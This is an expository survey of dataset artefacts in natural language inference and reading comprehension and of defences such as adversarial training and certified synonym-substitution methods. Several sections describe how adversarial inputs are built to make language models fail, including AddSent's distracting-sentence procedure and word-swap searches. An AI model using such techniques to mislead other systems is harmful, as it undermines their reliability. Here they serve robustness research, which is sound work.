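# Adversarial training and posterior regularisation as defences against dataset artefacts in language processing

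## Dataset artefacts and the two directions of error

Training on labelled examples rewards a language model for using anything in them that helps to predict the label. The model learns some of the reasoning the dataset's makers intended, but it also learns to use dataset artefacts, which are accidental regularities that predict the label without the reasoning the task should require. A model that relies on artefacts scores well on test data collected in the same way, because those data contain the same artefacts, but it fails when the artefacts are absent or suggest the wrong label.

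Researchers in natural language processing have two main families of defence. Adversarial training trains a model on inputs changed to make it fail, either by rewriting the text or by slightly shifting the numerical vectors that represent words. Posterior regularisation acts on the posterior, the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers given the input. It pushes them towards meeting some condition, for instance that questions about different dates should get different answers, or that a tiny change to the input should hardly change the probabilities. Each family repairs some errors. It is harder to say whether each also leaves or worsens others, partly because "kind of error" in this literature can mean either the direction in which a model errs (reacting too much or too little to a change in the input) or the artefact behind the error.

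### Two tasks and the people who wrote their data

Much of the evidence comes from two tasks. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labelled "neutral"). One premise in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. This premise entails the hypothesis that at least three people are on the dock, contradicts the hypothesis that she is not taking money for her sticks, and is neutral towards the hypothesis that she sells them to support her family.

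In reading comprehension, a model answers questions about a passage. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) has 107,785 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a run of words from the paragraph. One paragraph reports that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. A model asked which quarterback was 38 in that game should return "John Elway".

SNLI has some 550,000 sentence pairs, and its more varied successor MultiNLI (MNLI) has some 425,000. To collect that many, their creators paid crowd workers to read a premise and write three hypotheses for it, one per label. Workers who want to finish such a job quickly fall back on formulas. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) identified these formulas in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by measuring how much more often each word occurs with a label than it would by chance. For entailed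 hypotheses, workers made the premise vaguer: a dog became an animal, a beach became "outdoors", and an exact number became "at least". For neutral ones, they added a purpose or an adjective. For contradictions, they used "no" or "nobody", or said someone was asleep, which contradicts nearly any activity. Cats are also common in contradictions, probably because so many of the original photographs show dogs.

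Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. SNLI's instructions to annotators may have contributed to these artefacts, since their worked example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors" for the entailed hypothesis and had puppies running "to catch a stick" for the neutral one.

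A dataset can mislead a model even when every label is correct. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a toy dataset in which premises and hypotheses are strings of letters, and a premise entails a hypothesis exactly when their first letters match. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis also ends in a "c". A model can fit this data perfectly by checking for the "c" and ignoring the premise, as the paper's standard model did. On test data without the added "c", that model always answered "false" and was right half the time.

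### Classifiers that see only the hypothesis

If the label depends on how two sentences relate, a classifier given only one of them should do no better than always guessing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It classified 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on genres included in its training data and 52.3% on new ones, compared with about 35% for guessing.

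Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural sentence encoder, and on six of them did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest relative gains came where people had written the hypotheses (69.0% accuracy on SNLI). In five other datasets, people had only judged pairs they hadn't written, and on three of those the classifier did no better than guessing the most common label. Crowd writing can't be the only cause of the gains, though, because the hypothesis-only classifier scored 86.6% on a dataset about semantic roles that a program had generated from templates. The best published system, which also used the premise, had scored 80.6%.

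These numbers show that the signal is in the data, but not that a model given both sentences uses it. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into items their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and items it got wrong ("hard"), then ran three strong NLI models of the day on both parts. The best of them scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones; on MultiNLI the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. They interpreted the gap as heavy reliance on artefacts. The gap is at least suggestive, but 72.7% is also about twice what guessing would give, and some easy items depend on legitimate inferences, such as from "dog" to "animal". Gururangan and colleagues give such inferences as one reason not to just delete the easy items from the training data. Their other reason is that deletion can create new artefacts. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed,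 for example, the word becomes a sign that the label is something else.

*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports a more direct check, in which models trained on full pairs were tested without the premise. The accuracy of two pretrained networks, BERT and RoBERTa, fell to 35.5% and 35.2% on MultiNLI, about what a model would score by always predicting the most common label. An older recurrent network still scored 45.2%. So a dataset can contain an artefact without a given model depending on it alone. This evidence is weak, however, because an input with no premise resembles nothing in the training data. A network might default to one label on such inputs while still relying on the word "not" whenever a premise is present.

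### Word overlap

A challenge set avoids that difficulty. It is a test set built so that a model relying on a given artefact answers wrongly, with inputs that are otherwise complete and ordinary. The best-known one for NLI is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built to expose three related shortcuts:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The rule wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to entail "The doctor paid the actor".
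- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. The rule finds "The actor danced" inside "The doctor near the actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause in it. The rule gets "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

Training on MNLI encourages a model to adopt these rules. The training set has 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Of the 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could fit those 133 with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule.

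For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model could not infer the answer from who is likely to do what to whom. They also used only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in each relevant construction, since it would be unfair to fault a model for failing on grammar that was rare in its training data. Because the distinction between neutral and contradiction is often unclear in these sentences, they scored both as "non-entailment", so chance accuracy is 50%.

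Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always right where the shortcut gave the right answer. Where it failed, accuracy was below 10% in most cases. BERT did best overall, but its accuracy was very uneven. It got 39% of the items where the premise joins two people with "and" ("the actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "the actor saw the doctor"), and 0% of those where subject and object trade places. Such low scores come from both the data and the architecture. A network that takes a parse tree as part of its input did better on the subsequence and constituent items than two of the other models after training on the same data. MNLI therefore does contain some evidence against the shortcuts, but most of the networks failed to use it. Changing the training method could therefore help, as could changing the dataset.

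The finding has held up. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT after ordinary training scores 9.5% on the lexical overlap items where the shortcut fails, 1.4% on the subsequence items and 5.3% on the constituent items, averaged over three runs. The lexical overlap score varies widely between runs, but its average is far below chance.

### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017) introduced the founding test for reading comprehension in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They appended to a SQuAD passage one sentence that shared many words with the question but did not answer it. When they added to one passage that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, a strong system changed its answer from "John Elway" to "Jeff Dean".

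Their main procedure, AddSent, builds such sentences in four steps. Given the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program first swaps nouns and adjectives for antonyms, and names and numbers for similar ones, so that "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". It then looks up a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the real one, here "Central Park". Next it combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, crowd workers fix the grammar and remove any sentence that conflicts with the true answer. AddSent tries the remaining versions, up to five or so, on the model under test and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

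Jia and Liang ran this on 1,000 questions and sixteen published systems. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap between the given answer and the true one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and every system's score dropped. A second procedure, which searches for any ten-word string, grammatical or not, that makes the model answer wrongly, lowered the average F1 of four systems from 75.7 to 6.7.

Human scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but the drop reflects ordinary mistakes as well as confusion caused by the added sentences, because the score counts only the worst of several attempts. With one randomly chosen added sentence, people scored 89.2, while one of the better systems dropped from 80.0 to 46.9.

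### Over-sensitivity and over-stability

All of these tests change an input and observe the model's prediction. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) defines two ways the model can err, each with three conditions. Let f(x) be the model's prediction on an input x, and let O(x) be the true label, the one a perfectly reliable annotator would give. Suppose the model gets x right, so that f(x) = O(x), and let x′ be a changed version of x.

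| | Over-sensitivity | Over-stability |
|---|---|---|
| The changed input | x′ belongs to S(x), a set of permitted changes such as synonym swaps | x′ belongs to A(x), a set of permitted changes such as antonym swaps |
| The model's prediction | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | f(x′) = f(x) |
| The true label | O(x′) = O(x) | O(x′) ≠ O(x) |

In words: an over-sensitive model changes its answer although the right answer stayed the same, and an over-stable model keeps its answer although the right answer changed. Chen and colleagues call the corresponding inputs "fickle" and "obstinate". Other papers write "over-confident" or "undersensitive" for over-stability. Either way the model ends up wrong on x′. (With three labels there is a further way to be wrong which neither column covers: the truth moves from entailment to contradiction, and the prediction moves to neutral.)

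*Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (Zhou, Huang and Zhu, 2019) illustrates both errors with a single question. According to a short document, New York has been the largest city in America since the 1790s, and Philadelphia had the most people in the 1780s. The question is which city was the largest in the 1790s, and the model answers New York. Changing "1790s" to "nineties of the 18th century" does not change the right answer, so a model that switches to Philadelphia is over-sensitive. Changing "1790s" to "1780s" makes Philadelphia the right answer, so a model that still answers New York is over-stable.

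Zhou and colleagues suggest that both errors have a common cause. Networks represent words as vectors, and the distance between vectors is a poor guide to whether the correct answer has changed. Similar names have vectors that lie close together even when the names mean different things. Exchanging "America" and "Canada" therefore barely changes the representation, and the network's answer stays the same. "1790s" and its long paraphrase have quite different representations, so replacing one with the other is liable to change the answer.

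The usual measure of both errors is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack produces the intended error, so lower is better. When Chen and colleagues attacked a normally trained BERT on MNLI, synonym swaps changed its answer on 36.6% of inputs, and antonym swaps left its answer unchanged on 57.5%. These two rates don't show that BERT is more over-stable than over-sensitive, because the synonym attack could replace any number of words and the antonym attack only one, and each had its own search constraints. Such rates are good for comparing models under the same attack, which is how Chen and colleagues use them when they train on synonyms and test on antonyms.

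They also depend on the assumptions that synonyms keep the label and antonyms flip it, because nobody relabels every changed input by hand. Chen and colleagues give counterexamples to both. Swapping "race" for "competition" ruins the phrase "the whole race of human kind", and changing great weather to bad weather does not affect the label for a hypothesis about going outdoors if the rest of the premise is that we should go out anyway. How often this matters varies by method. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, a survey by Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), cites work which found that a significant portion of supposedly label-preserving changes did not preserve the label or left human raters in disagreement. When that happens, a model that rightly changes its answer is recorded as over-sensitive.

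### One test, two diagnoses

By these definitions, the distracting-sentence test should count as a test of over-sensitivity, because the added sentence changes the model's answer without changing the correct one.

Jia and Liang say the opposite, that the models suffer from "overstability". They contrast their examples with the familiar ones from computer vision, where invisible noise makes a network misread a picture. Their models, they argue, cannot tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. Asked where Tesla moved in 1880, a model treats a sentence about Tadakatsu moving to Chicago in 1881 as though it were about Tesla moving there in 1880.

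Both descriptions are correct, but they concern different pairs of inputs. The formal definition compares the passage with and without the extra sentence, where the correct answer stays the same but the prediction changes. Jia and Liang compare the extra sentence with an imagined one that would answer the question. These sentences differ greatly in meaning, but the model treats them alike. The test scores only the first comparison, since the model never sees the imagined sentence.

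Later work has mostly classified AddSent by the diagnosis of over-stability rather than by the error its score measures. Zhou and colleagues group the AddSent data with SQuAD questions that have no answer in the passage, and label both "semantic different", their category for over-stability. The label fits the unanswerable questions, because a small change has made the old answer wrong and a model that still gives it is over-stable in the formal sense. It doesn't fit AddSent, where the added sentence leaves the correct answer unchanged and the model errs by changing its answer. A single score on the combined pool (8,032 test examples) therefore mixes two directions of error, and a method could raise it by fixing either one.

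Wang and colleagues distinguish whether a change preserves the meaning of the input from whether it preserves the label. Their survey lists the distracting sentences as both "semantic-modifying" and label-preserving. Since the label defines the direction of an error, improvement on AddSent is evidence about over-sensitivity, however a paper classifies it. It may also be evidence about over-stability if the model has learned to compare names and dates properly, but that needs a separate test in which the right answer changes.

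### The artefact is a separate matter

The direction of an error does not reveal which artefact produced it, and one artefact can produce errors in both directions. Suppose a model answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not". In the loading dock example, rephrasing the entailed hypothesis as "It is not the case that fewer than three people are on the dock" preserves its meaning, but the model switches to "contradiction", so it is over-sensitive. Another hypothesis says that the woman is not taking money for her sticks. If the premise is rewritten so that she is giving them away, the correct label becomes "entailment", but the model still answers "contradiction" because of the same shortcut, so it is over-stable.

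Relying on word overlap also causes errors in both directions. In HANS, swapping the subject and object of a sentence usually changes the correct label, but a model that relies on overlap still predicts "entailment". In AddSent, adding a sentence that overlaps with the question makes the model change its answer, even though the correct answer stays the same.

The claim that a defence repairs one type of error and worsens another could mean that it reduces over-sensitivity but increases over-stability. It could also mean that the model relies less on one artefact, such as negation words, and more on another, such as overlap. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. A method that removes a named artefact may reduce both over-sensitivity and over-stability for that artefact but do nothing about other artefacts. A method that makes a model steadier in general would affect many artefacts,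 reducing over-sensitivity but increasing over-stability.

### Where models stand in 2026

Most of the original measurements used networks that are tiny by present standards. Tests on larger models suggest that the problem is smaller in them and takes a different form.

Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found an artefact subtler than negation. Across four NLI datasets, the verbs in a hypothesis tend to be more common than those in its premise when the premise entails the hypothesis, and less common when it does not. They split the Levy/Holt test set into items that follow this pattern and items that go against it, and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random entailed pair above a random non-entailed one, so a score of 50 is chance. The subscores below are for models as released and after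 fine-tuning on another inference dataset.

| Model | Follows pattern, as released | Against pattern, as released | Follows pattern, fine-tuned | Against pattern, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

The gap appears at every model size, including 70 billion parameters. With fine-tuning, Mistral gained 18 points on the items that follow the pattern and under two on the others, while DeepSeek got worse on the others. An average over the whole test set would have shown healthy progress in inference. Yet the pattern isn't purely accidental. General words are more common than specific ones, and specific statements entail general ones, as "she whispered" entails "she talked". Frequency is therefore a fair proxy for a real relation,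 which is presumably why it is so useful to models, and this makes the line between an artefact and a legitimate clue less clear than the definition suggests.

Some newer datasets look better protected. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports that two models with 27 billion parameters scored 77 to 88 F1 with the premise and 21 to 29 in a hypothesis-only control, below the 33 expected from guessing. This suggests that the models relied on the premise, but it is weaker evidence that the data is free of artefacts, because a model that has not been trained on a dataset's hypotheses has had no chance to learn their quirks. The 2018 classifiers were so revealing because they had that training.

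Generating the text by machine does not remove the problem either. In *JustLogic* (2025), a benchmark of machine-generated deductions, any statement that the passage shows to be true or false appears in the passage in some form, while "uncertain" statements come from outside it. A rule that only checks for overlapping words gets 71.8% of the test items right, compared with 35.0% for always answering "uncertain".

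The frontier models of late 2026 make few mistakes on elementary questions, so the interesting measure is their consistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 families of four closely related prompts, easy for people, and gave each prompt to 18 models six times. They report single-try accuracy and a much stricter measure, the probability that a model is right on four tries at each of the four prompts, sixteen answers in all. The top five models score 96% to 98% on single tries but average 85.8% on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by under seven points on single tries (91.2% against 97.8%) and by 29 points on the strict measure (63.0% against 92.4%).

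Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a single error in sixteen tries fails the whole family. If errors fell at random across all tries, a model with 97.8% accuracy would get through sixteen only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra does far better than that because its errors are concentrated in a few prompts that it nearly always gets wrong. These failures rarely look like a missing ability. Among the top twelve models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on exactly one of the four prompts, and it was often the same prompt for different companies' models. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but almost never failed the other three. That could point to a shared shortcut, or the variant may be harder in some way its authors missed.

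Kelly and colleagues' variants sometimes change the right answer and sometimes don't, so a failed family is not by itself evidence of either direction of error. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers come from misreading images, which has little to do with language. The errors most similar to over-stability make up about 8% of wrong answers. In these, the model either accepts a false premise or answers the familiar version of a question and misses the detail that changed, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition is different. An AI judge assigned these categories, with spot checks by people, so the 8% figure is rough. These errors make up less than 1% of all answers, on prompts the researchers selected because some earlier model got them wrong.

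## What adversarial training rewards a model for

Ordinary training adjusts a model until its average loss on the training examples is small, where the loss is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Adversarial training sets a harder target. The loss should stay small even after someone has changed each example in the most damaging way the rules permit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a paper on image recognition, wrote this target as a "min-max" objective:

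> minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its label, and θ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. δ is a change to the input, S is the set of permitted changes, and L is the loss. For images, S usually contains every change that lightens or darkens each pixel by at most a small amount ε.

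The inner part, the maximum, is an attack. It holds the parameters fixed and searches for the permitted change to the input that gives the highest loss. An exact search is infeasible for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, moves the input back into the permitted region if it has left, and repeats. The outer part, the minimum, keeps the changed input and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on it. The attack then runs again on the updated model. If the loss ends up small for every change in S, none of those changes can fool the model, but changes outside S still might.

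Both parts use the label y of the original x, and no one relabels x + δ. The objective therefore has a built-in assumption that no permitted change alters the right answer. Where this assumption holds, the objective rewards a model only for removing over-sensitivity. But if S contains a change that does alter the right answer, the objective rewards the model for keeping the old answer, which is over-stability.

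A few bad entries in S can do disproportionate damage because the inner search tends to select them. Suppose the premise "She talked to two men" and the hypothesis "She talked" are labelled entailment, and a careless synonym list allows "spoke" and "whispered" in place of "talked". A good model might give entailment a probability of 0.9 for the original hypothesis, 0.6 for "She spoke", and 0.05 for "She whispered", since people can talk without whispering. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of these probabilities, which gives 0.11, 0.51 and 3.00. The search picks "She whispered" because it has the highest loss, and the update then pushes the model towards calling it entailed. A worse model that does not distinguish talking from whispering would not be pushed in this way.

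### Rewriting the training text

Researchers had to adapt the inner search to text because words, unlike pixels, can't change by tiny amounts. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts attacks on text by whether they alter characters, words or whole sentences. The main training methods for text mostly deal with words.

The most direct method rewrites training examples and adds them to the data with their old labels. Its difficulty is cost. A sentence of N words with M possible replacements for each has (M + 1)^N − 1 altered versions, which for twenty words and four synonyms apiece is about 95 trillion. Attacks therefore search by rules of thumb, and even so some of them run the model tens of thousands of times to alter one example. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, made the search cheap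 enough for routine training. Their method, A2T ("Attacking to Training"), works as follows:

1. Train the model normally for one pass through the data.
2. Before each of three further passes, attack training examples until there are enough successful alterations to equal 20% of the dataset.
3. In each attacked text, rank the words by how strongly a small shift in a word's vector would affect the loss. This takes one run of the model forwards and backwards, whereas older attacks delete each word in turn and run the model again every time.
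4. Replace words in that order with close neighbours from a fixed table of word vectors, which its makers had adjusted to bring synonyms together. Reject a replacement if it changes the part of speech, or if a small network that scores sentence similarity finds the new text too different.
5. Train on the original and altered texts with equal weight, using the original label for both.

An attack on 1,000 film reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler, an older attack of the same kind.

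A2T covers the synonym swaps that its search can find, and Yoo and Qi report that it also helps against some other word-substitution attacks. It does not cover inserted or deleted words, changed word order, or added sentences like those of Jia and Liang. It also excludes changes that should alter the model's answer, such as swapping in a well-chosen antonym.

Yoo and Qi also tried a variant in which BERT proposes the replacements. BERT chooses words that fit the context, but these can change the meaning, since both "good" and "bad" can complete "the film was ...". This variant tended to lower accuracy on ordinary test data and on data from other domains, while the synonym version could raise both. A plausible cause is that some altered texts no longer matched their labels, though BERT's replacements may also do harm for other reasons.

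### Shifting the word vectors

An alternative is to leave the words alone and change the vectors that represent them, which can move by any amount. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow computed the gradient g of the log-probability of the correct label with respect to all the word vectors in a text. They then moved the vectors by −ε g/‖g‖, a step of length ε in the direction that lowers that probability fastest, and trained on the result with the label unchanged. They had to rescale the vectors to a standard size first, because otherwise the model could have made the shift harmless by learning very long vectors. They also described "virtual" adversarial training, which replaces the label with the model's own prediction and so belongs with posterior regularisation.

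The shifted vectors do not correspond to any words, so no attacker could type the altered text. Miyato and colleagues therefore presented the method as a way to make classifiers more accurate and stopped calling it a defence. The method cut the error rate on film reviews from 7.39% to 6.21%, while random shifts cut it only to 7.20%.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) replaced the single step with several. A standard multi-step attack computes gradients at every step but trains the model only on the final result. The same computation also yields the gradients needed to update the model, with almost no extra computation, so FreeLB averages them over all the steps and makes one update. In effect, the model trains on several shifted copies of each text at different distances from the original. FreeLB raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, from 78.3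 to 79.4.

Zhu and colleagues worked with vectors partly because they doubted that anyone could build label-preserving word swaps without human checks, given how much a word's meaning depends on its context. They still rely on a fixed label, since they keep the shift small "to preserve the semantics" and assume that the prediction should stay the same.

They also describe their attack as strictly stronger than one that edits text, because vectors can move to points that don't correspond to any word. This is true only for edits that fit within the permitted distance. The limit applies to the whole text, so a paraphrase that replaces ten words may exceed it while a one-word change that reverses the meaning falls within it. Methods like this also can't represent added or deleted words, since the number of vectors stays the same.

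### Random synonyms with a certificate

A better attack might still succeed against any of these methods. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) proves that no attack can succeed if it is limited to a defined list of changes. SAFER keeps two lists for each word. The synonym list contains the replacements an attacker may use, which are the words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original word's vector (1 means that they point in the same direction). The perturbation list, used by the defender, contains up to 100 words that can be reached from the original through chains of synonyms.

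During training, SAFER replaces the words of each text with random choices from the perturbation lists and keeps the label. It does not search for the worst-case replacements. At test time, it makes many copies of the input with words randomly replaced in the same way, runs the model on each, and returns the most common answer.

The certificate depends on how much the words' perturbation lists overlap. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym and the two words' lists share 95 of their 100 entries, the vote can change only through the 5% of random draws that the lists do not share. With several swaps, the overlaps multiply. If a text has three replaceable words with worst-case overlaps of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.97, the product is 0.903, so no combination of swaps can move any answer's share of the vote by more than 9.7 percentage points. The attacker can take at most that much from the leading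 answer and add the same amount to the runner-up, so the lead must exceed twice the possible movement. An answer with 85% of the vote and a runner-up at 10% is therefore safe. If the first overlap were only 0.60, the possible movement would be 43 points, and the 75-point lead would be too small for a certificate.

This covers every combination of listed swaps, however many words the attacker replaces. It does not cover words outside the lists, which Ye and colleagues leave to future work, or insertions, deletions or reordering. Newer certified methods such as *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) also focus on word substitution.

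The proof establishes that the answer stays the same, but the lists determine whether it should. Ye and colleagues expect every listed swap to preserve the meaning for a human reader. However, when a chain of synonyms links fewer than 100 words, all of those words share a single perturbation list, so the voting classifier cannot distinguish between them, even if the meaning has drifted from one end of the chain to the other.

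When Ye and colleagues raised the maximum list length from 20 words to 1,000 with a small convolutional network, accuracy on unaltered film reviews fell from 88.5% to 67.5%. The gap between that accuracy and the certified accuracy shrank from 22.9 points to 2.4, so the classifier had become extremely stable as its accuracy fell. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes the extreme case, in which a system that represents every sentence by the same code is perfectly stable but useless.

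### When distance and meaning disagree

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) generalised the problem of the fixed label to an argument about distance. They call a distance aligned with the true labels if, for any input, everything with the same label is closer than anything with a different label. Simple distances between images or word vectors are not aligned, so a method that makes a model's predictions constant within some distance can make the model ignore changes that alter the true label.

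In the earlier example, the largest American city in the 1790s was New York. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the version of the question with "nineties of the 18th century" lies at distance 3 from the original, and the version with "1780s", whose answer is Philadelphia, lies at distance 1. Suppose also that a model answers the original correctly and gives the same answer to every version within a radius r of it.

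| Radius r | "nineties of the 18th century" (distance 3) | "1780s" (distance 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | May be right or wrong | May be right or wrong |
| 2 | May be right or wrong | Certainly wrong |
| 4 | Certainly right | Certainly wrong |

No radius includes the paraphrase but excludes the changed date. A small radius allows over-sensitive errors, though the model may still handle the paraphrase correctly. A radius of 1 or more guarantees the over-stable error. Chen and colleagues extended the argument to text, where several synonym swaps can move a sentence further than one antonym swap.

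A better distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfectly aligned one is as hard as the task itself, because anyone who had it could classify any input by finding the nearest labelled example.

They tested the argument on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their program took a digit, found the most similar training image of a different digit, and altered the first towards the second within a set limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand for each of two kinds of limit, and 40 people then labelled the results. One of the models they tested had been proven to give the original label at least 87% of the time under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 automatically altered digits within that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the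 hand-altered digits, agreement was 12%.

Models trained to resist larger changes also did worse on these altered digits. Even models trained for changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable than an undefended one. On digits whose label had changed within a limit of 0.3, the undefended network agreed with people only 33% of the time, compared with 0% for a network trained by PGD for that same limit. These are small samples from one very simple dataset, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

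A model this insensitive to changes in its input can still be accurate on normal test data if it relies on dataset artefacts. Tramèr and colleagues describe a toy dataset in which the true label is the sign of one feature, whose value is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature is +1 or −1 and nearly always agrees with the label, but only by an accident of how the data were cleaned. A change of 0.6 can flip the sign of the first feature, and the true label with it. A model trained to resist changes of up to 0.99 does best by ignoring that feature and using the second, an artefact whose sign such changes cannot flip. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a similar artefact. It should have little to do with whether a digit is an 8, but in that dataset it predicts this fairly well, and it remains predictive after small changes to the pixels.

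This suggests that word-substitution training might affect some artefacts in NLI data more than others. Replacing single words with synonyms does not change the length of a hypothesis and usually leaves "not" in place, so the training does not penalise a model for relying on either. It can reduce word overlap, because a word replaced in one sentence no longer matches the same word in the other. Synonym training could therefore reduce a model's reliance on overlap but leave its reliance on length and negation intact, or even increase it. This is a prediction from the training objective, which only experiments with each artefact can confirm.

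### What the argument assumes

Adversarial training forces an error only if the permitted set contains an input with a different label. If every permitted change is a true paraphrase, the model should give the same answer throughout, and the objective does not reward over-stability. Text has an advantage over images here, because a synonym list can include a distant paraphrase and exclude a nearby antonym, which no radius can do. In practice, A2T and SAFER both build their lists from distances between vectors, so the mismatch returns to the extent that the vectors are poor. Both use vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

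Whether two words are interchangeable also depends on the task, so a list of interchangeable words checked for one task may be unsafe for another. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a system that only has to tell odd from even can treat 2 and 6 as the same input, but a system that needs the remainder after division by 3 can't. Likewise, "talked" and "whispered" may be interchangeable for judging whether a film review is favourable, but not for deciding what a sentence entails.

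The argument also treats distance as fixed, but in vector-based training the vectors change as the model learns. After normal training in the experiments of Miyato and colleagues, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", presumably because the two words occur in the same grammatical positions. After adversarial training it was nineteenth, and the distance between the two had grown from 0.361 to 0.463. The training data contained favourable and unfavourable reviews, so if the two words had stayed close, shifting one towards the other would have kept producing large losses, which the model could reduce by moving them apart. Labelled contrasts can therefore correct the distance, but only where the data contain them. For "1780s" and "1790s", the data would need to include questions in which the decade alone changes the answer. A2T and SAFER take their neighbours from a table that training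 does not update, so training cannot correct their permitted swaps in this way.

However, over-stability can spread beyond the permitted set. On MNIST, a model trained against changes of only 0.2 was more over-stable than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more, even though a model trained against changes of up to 0.3 had very little resistance to changes of 0.4. A list of perfect paraphrases would remove the forced error, but a network that learned to be stable on paraphrases could still apply some of that stability to other changes.

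One remedy for over-stability is to stop holding the label fixed. Wang and colleagues describe a complementary line of work that makes small changes to the input that do alter the right answer, and expects the model to change its answer too. Someone then has to supply the new labels, and much of the appeal of the usual objective is that it avoids this work. Recent work on images has loosened the objective in other ways. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) argues that the standard objective pushes the difference between a network's internal representations of the original and changed inputs towards zero, and proposes letting that difference grow with the size of the change. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) adjusts the training labels themselves. The first aims for a better balance between accuracy and resistance to attack,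 and the second for more even performance across classes, so neither directly addresses over-stability.

### Robustness to one family of changes against another

A model may be unable to resist every permitted change, even if all of the changes preserve the label. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* for a simple dataset and two kinds of attack. A "spread" attack may change every feature a little. A "concentrated" attack may make only a limited total change, but can apply all of it to a single feature.

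Each example in the dataset has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak features lean slightly towards it. If there are a hundred weak features, each averaging 0.2 in the label's direction with random noise of standard deviation 1, their sum has the right sign about 98% of the time. The concentrated attack has a budget of 2, exactly enough to flip the strong feature. The spread attack can move every feature by 0.4, which reverses the lean of all the weak features and barely affects the strong one.

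An input whose strong feature suggests +1 while its weak features lean towards −1 could be a true +1 after a spread attack or a true −1 after a concentrated one. The two cases look the same, so any answer is wrong in one of them. Averaged over the two attacks, any model's error rate is therefore at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. A model can resist one attack only by relying on features that the other attack controls.

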